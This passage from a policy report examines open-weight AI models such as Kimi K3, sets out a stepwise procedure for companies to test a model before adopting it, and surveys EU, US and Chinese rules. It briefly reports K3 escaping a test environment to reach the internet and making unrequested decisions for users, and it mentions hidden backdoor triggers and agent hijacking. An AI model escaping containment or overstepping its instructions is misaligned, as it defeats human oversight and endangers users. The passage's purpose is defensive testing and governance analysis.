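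The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus needs about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a good home GPU. Researchers develop their methods on models of this size. As a result, the largest models, which have the most dangerous abilities, have the fewest people able to examine them closely.

Outsiders have still made useful discoveries about large open models. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier, and cite work by Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Irregular discovered that GLM-5.3 tends to reproduce code from memory. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 and found that it may resist hijacking, in which hidden instructions take over an agent, better than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

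Khanna cites reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. The researcher who reported it described K3 as "very good at following a goal by any means necessary". Moonshot had warned of milder behaviour at launch, listing "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations and saying that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. A developer's own list of limitations is therefore a good place to start when choosing what to test.

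### A procedure for adopting a model

A company can do these checks in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Decide what the model is for.** List the data and tools it will have access to, and the test results that would rule it out. If nobody can name such a result, the company isn't ready to test.
2. **Check the files.** Download them from the developer's own account and compare their hashes with the published ones. A mismatch is a failure, and so is a model that will not load without running code that nobody has reviewed.
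3. **Read the licence and model card in the folder.** Other pages can be wrong. NVIDIA's page, for example, labels K3's licence "Modified MIT", although Moonshot wrote its own. The check fails if the card reports no safety tests or describes tests of a different checkpoint.
4. **Reproduce a few published scores on an isolated machine.** If the results are much lower, look for a mistake in the setup first. Any attempt by the model to reach the internet without permission is a more serious failure.
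5. **Test the model on the company's own work.** Include harmful requests, ambiguous instructions and political questions in every language that customers will use. Warning signs include answers that change with the language and actions that nobody asked for.
6. **Look for triggers.** Repeat some of the tests with different dates, company names and tools, and read the log of tool calls as well as the answers. An unexplained call or a sudden change in behaviour means that the check has failed.
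7. **Repeat steps 5 and 6 after any fine-tuning or compression.** A clear drop in refusals is a failure even if the average score stays the same.
8. **If a host will run the model, compare its copy with a trusted one.** The check fails if a gap is too large to be chance and the company's own software does not explain it.
9. **Start with few permissions and keep monitoring.** Ask the same private test questions every month. If the answers change noticeably when nobody has changed the model, find out why before giving it more access.

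A mismatched hash may only mean that a download was incomplete, so the company should first download the file again. If the model makes an unexplained tool call, the company should disconnect it, save the logs and the exact files, and try to reproduce the call on an isolated machine. It should also tell the developer and any host, because other companies may be running the same copy.

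## What governments require and what they can do after publication

A company that adopts an open model depends heavily on what the developer discloses, and governments can make some of that disclosure compulsory. Governments have the most power before publication, when they can demand tests and documents or try to stop the release. Once people have copied the weights, a government can give orders only to those it can identify, such as the developer, large hosts and established businesses.

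### What the EU exempts open models from

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally its developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that these duties apply wherever the provider is based, and that uploading a model to a public download site counts as putting it on the EU market. Moonshot therefore has duties for Kimi K3, as Mistral does for Large 4, but Hugging Face does not become the provider by hosting the files.

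Under *Article 53* of the Act, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act waives this requirement and the first two duties if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because, as *Recital 104* explains, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

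The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Their developers must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The exemption exists because open models are already fairly transparent. It makes sense to end it for these models, because transparency does not make a model less useful for attacking a hospital.

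### The computing threshold

The Act presumes systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model. A common approximation for the main training run is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained K3 on, but the formula gives the number at which a model would cross the threshold. The last column uses the threshold in California's law, which is ten times higher.

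| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ (EU) | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 32 trillion | 320 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion | 400 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion | 1,040 trillion |

The much smaller Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so K3 very probably exceeds the EU threshold. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash has 552 billion total parameters but may not exceed it, because the calculation depends on active parameters.

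The official count also includes fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private training data, but not the computing used to train another model from which the developer distils. A developer that trains a model on a closed model's answers can therefore produce a more capable model for the same official count. The Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

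A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The developer can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones and therefore poses no systemic risk. The Commission expects the meaning of "most advanced" to change as models improve, so this argument is an obvious one for a developer whose open models are several months behind. The Commission should be slow to accept it, because K3 could already attack small company networks when it was well behind the best closed models. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and planned safeguards do not justify an exception.

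### Whether a revenue clause forfeits the exemption

Under the guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it requires a separate commercial licence for specific uses, or extra licensing above a certain number of users. Charging for use above a certain scale also counts as monetisation, which rules out the exemption. The guidelines don't mention revenue limits or name K3, but K3's hosting clause and Muse Spark Open's revenue limit closely fit these descriptions, so both models would probably not qualify for the exemption.

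The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences should qualify for the exemption. Kimi K2's licence might too, because it only requires large products to display the model's name, and the guidelines allow developers to require attribution. An acceptable use policy doesn't automatically disqualify a licence, which may restrict uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

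The question makes little practical difference for K3, because a model with systemic risk gets no exemption under any licence. The clause matters more for smaller models. If a start-up outside the EU published a 30-billion-parameter model on K3's terms, it would have to write the documentation and appoint a representative. It could avoid both by choosing Apache 2.0. A developer that expects substantial hosting revenue can probably afford the documentation and the representative.

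### EU powers over weights that people have already copied

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers. Under Article 93 it can also ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. The same limit applies to a developer that refuses to provide information or blocks an evaluation.

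If the Commission asked Moonshot to recall K3, the company could delete the files from its Hugging Face page, stop serving European customers and try to end its agreements with hosts. DeepSeek could do less about V4-Pro, because the MIT licence lets hosts use the model without a separate agreement. Neither company could retrieve the copies on other people's machines.

The Commission would also struggle to hold people responsible for dangerous modified versions. Under its guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If K3 only just reached the EU threshold, a third would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning K3 on the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models would take:

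6 × 104 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 1/17,500 of the amount that would make the person a provider. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the change in risk was significant, but it would first have to find the person.

Publication makes it easier for the Commission to use its power to test a model. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. The Commission can download an open model and test it without such an agreement, though it still needs the developer's cooperation to see unpublished test results or rejected checkpoints. However, the Commission's own results come too late to stop the release. The Act's preamble gives the difficulty of ensuring compliance after an open release as a reason for early notification. Notification is probably the EU's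 most useful tool for open models, because the Commission can ask about the developer's tests while the developer still has the only copy of the model.

How well this works depends on staffing and developers' cooperation. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance. Meta had not signed by May 2026 and could expect more requests for information.

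### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a model is deployed when its developer makes it available for others to use, copy or modify, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The law has no exemption for open models. Developers must publish a report on a model by the time they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must describe how they protect unreleased weights, so publishing weights is not in itself a security failure under the law.

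SB 53 may miss most of the largest open models of 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold through pretraining alone. Later training also counts, so a model like K3.1 Pro, for which Moonshot used much more computing power in the final phase, could come closer. The stricter duties also depend on revenue, so a smaller developer would avoid them.

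New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Its main duties begin in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule could have stopped a dangerous open release, but the amendments removed it. Both laws now mainly require developers to explain what they did, and neither gives the state a way to recall published weights.

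### Export controls and published weights

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models and could switch them off. According to Martin, Anthropic blocked all customers in December from using Claude for work on breaking encryption, after reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research. If the weights had been published, neither step would have affected people who already had a copy.

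US export rules generally do not cover published software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but expressly excluded published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect.

An American developer could therefore, in principle, free a model from export controls by publishing it. This is a strange result if the controls are meant to keep dangerous abilities from foreign adversaries. The government could try to forbid publication in advance, but it would probably face a free-speech challenge in court. Export controls are even less useful against Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it is a Chinese model that American users are importing.

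The US government can still restrict the chips that developers need. On 16 November 2026 it issued rules to limit remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Such rules might delay the next Chinese model, but they don't affect weights that developers have already published.

It is less clear how far the administration's newer system for reviewing advanced models covers open ones. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use the latest closed models, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The headline of クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) described open-weight models as outside the American safety review and called this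 a strange line to draw. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still had not published its framework, so it remained unclear which models the framework covers. An exemption for open weights would be hard to justify on safety grounds, because only a review before release can prevent copies.

### Washington's options for Chinese models

Parts of the Trump administration had tried to restrict Chinese open models in 2025, but officials who worried about harming innovation blocked them. The launch of Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. By then several of those officials had left. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options that Axios reported:

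- **Export blacklist:** the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List.
- **Supply-chain rules:** the department had also drafted rules aimed at Chinese open models.
- **Procurement rules:** the government could use its own buying power to discourage Chinese models.
- **Liability for hosts:** companies hosting Chinese models would have to guarantee their security and pay if someone later compromised them.
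- **Security warnings:** the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could warn businesses about the risks.

Officials reportedly preferred gradual pressure to a formal ban, and one source called this approach "slower and more durable".

The Entity List may do little to restrict downloads of a listed firm's models, because it mainly restricts what companies may supply to the firm, not what they receive from it. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, argues that courts might treat a plain download as a transfer of "information", which some of the government's powers do not cover.

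Interconnected points out that K3's hosting clause makes restrictions easier to apply. A cloud company that signs an agreement with Moonshot is clearly doing business with it, so the government could use sanctions or its power to block risky technology transactions with companies from rival countries.

In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies if it found they had stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. Officials had not restricted or punished any of them by 20 November, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. In December Martin still described K3.1 Pro as a model anyone could download.

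In November, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a plan to make American companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb told Reuters that it mostly uses American models and runs the Chinese ones through approved American providers.

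A disclosure rule would need to define "use" carefully. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it runs on its own systems. Cursor built Composer 2 on a version of Kimi, and Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. A rule covering all three cases might require many companies to disclose, including some that don't know which models their suppliers used. If the rule covered only unmodified models, a company could avoid it with a little fine-tuning.

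Disclosure would help customers who care where a model comes from, and it is much less burdensome than a ban. But customers can't learn from a "Chinese" label whether anyone has tested the model or where their data goes. A more useful notice would name the exact model, its host and any independent tests, whatever the model's country of origin.

### China's rules and attitude

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Running a public chatbot in China on published weights counts as offering such a service, but it is unclear whether publishing the weights for download does. The rules therefore focus on what Chinese users see, and much less on what someone abroad might do with the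 weights.

China officially supports open release. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who said in March that China encourages open source to make AI more accessible. The statement gives little idea of what officials would do about a model they considered dangerous.

China could start restricting exports of model weights, as it did with recommendation algorithms in 2020, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. The Chinese government is also best placed to stop Moonshot or DeepSeek before they publish, so an agreement with it on testing could lead to checks on their models before release, which American rules for American companies cannot require.

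### Whom each measure reaches

| Measure | Developer | Host | Business user | Anonymous downloader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties before release | Yes | Not merely for hosting | Only after very large changes to the model, or if the developer excludes the EU | No |
| EU recall request | Yes | Through any agreement with the developer | No | No |
| California and New York laws | If it meets the thresholds | No | No | No |
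| Sanctions on a Chinese developer | Yes | Yes, if it signs or pays | Yes, if it signs or pays | Hardly |
| Liability for hosts | Through lost hosting deals | Yes | Through higher prices or fewer hosts | No |
| Procurement rules | Through lost sales | If it supplies the government | If it supplies the government | No |
| Security warnings | Through its reputation | Through customers' choices | Yes, but it can ignore them | No |
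| Disclosure of Chinese models | Through lost customers | Depends on the rule | Yes | No |

None of these measures does much about someone who already has a copy and uses it in secret. Ordinary criminal law applies to that person, but the police have to catch them to enforce it.

*Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reports that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce, a point that critics of a ban emphasise. Copies exist in many countries, and a renamed or retrained model is hard to recognise. A ban would also deprive law-abiding companies of a cheap tool that criminals would still have.

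Supporters can reply that a ban can have a large effect without reaching everyone. Most people use K3 through a host, so if the large American cloud companies stopped offering Chinese models, American businesses would probably use them much less. This argument is strong if the aim is to prevent American companies from depending on Chinese suppliers, but weak if the aim is to prevent cyberattacks, since an attacker can rent a server abroad.

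Critics also see protectionism. David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition", and sources told Axios that large AI companies or their allies proposed limits on open models every few months. A ban would leave American customers with fewer cheap alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese experts quoted by Zhang in a state newspaper make a similar complaint, though the newspaper has its own interest in publishing it.

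Security officials' concerns about Chinese models are better founded than critics allow. A Chinese developer might hide a trigger in a model or come under pressure from its government, and running the model on an American server would not remove the trigger. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also says risks remain when American companies use their own infrastructure. These concerns justify testing and strict limits on sensitive government use, but not treating a shop's translation tool like a model that controls a power station.

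A developer's nationality is the wrong test for misuse, because an American open model as good at hacking as K3.1 Pro would be just as useful to a criminal. The EU's approach to misuse is better because its duties depend on a model's abilities and apply equally to Moonshot, Meta and Mistral. But the Commission still depends on foreign developers cooperating before they publish, and the threat of a fine may not persuade a company with few European customers.
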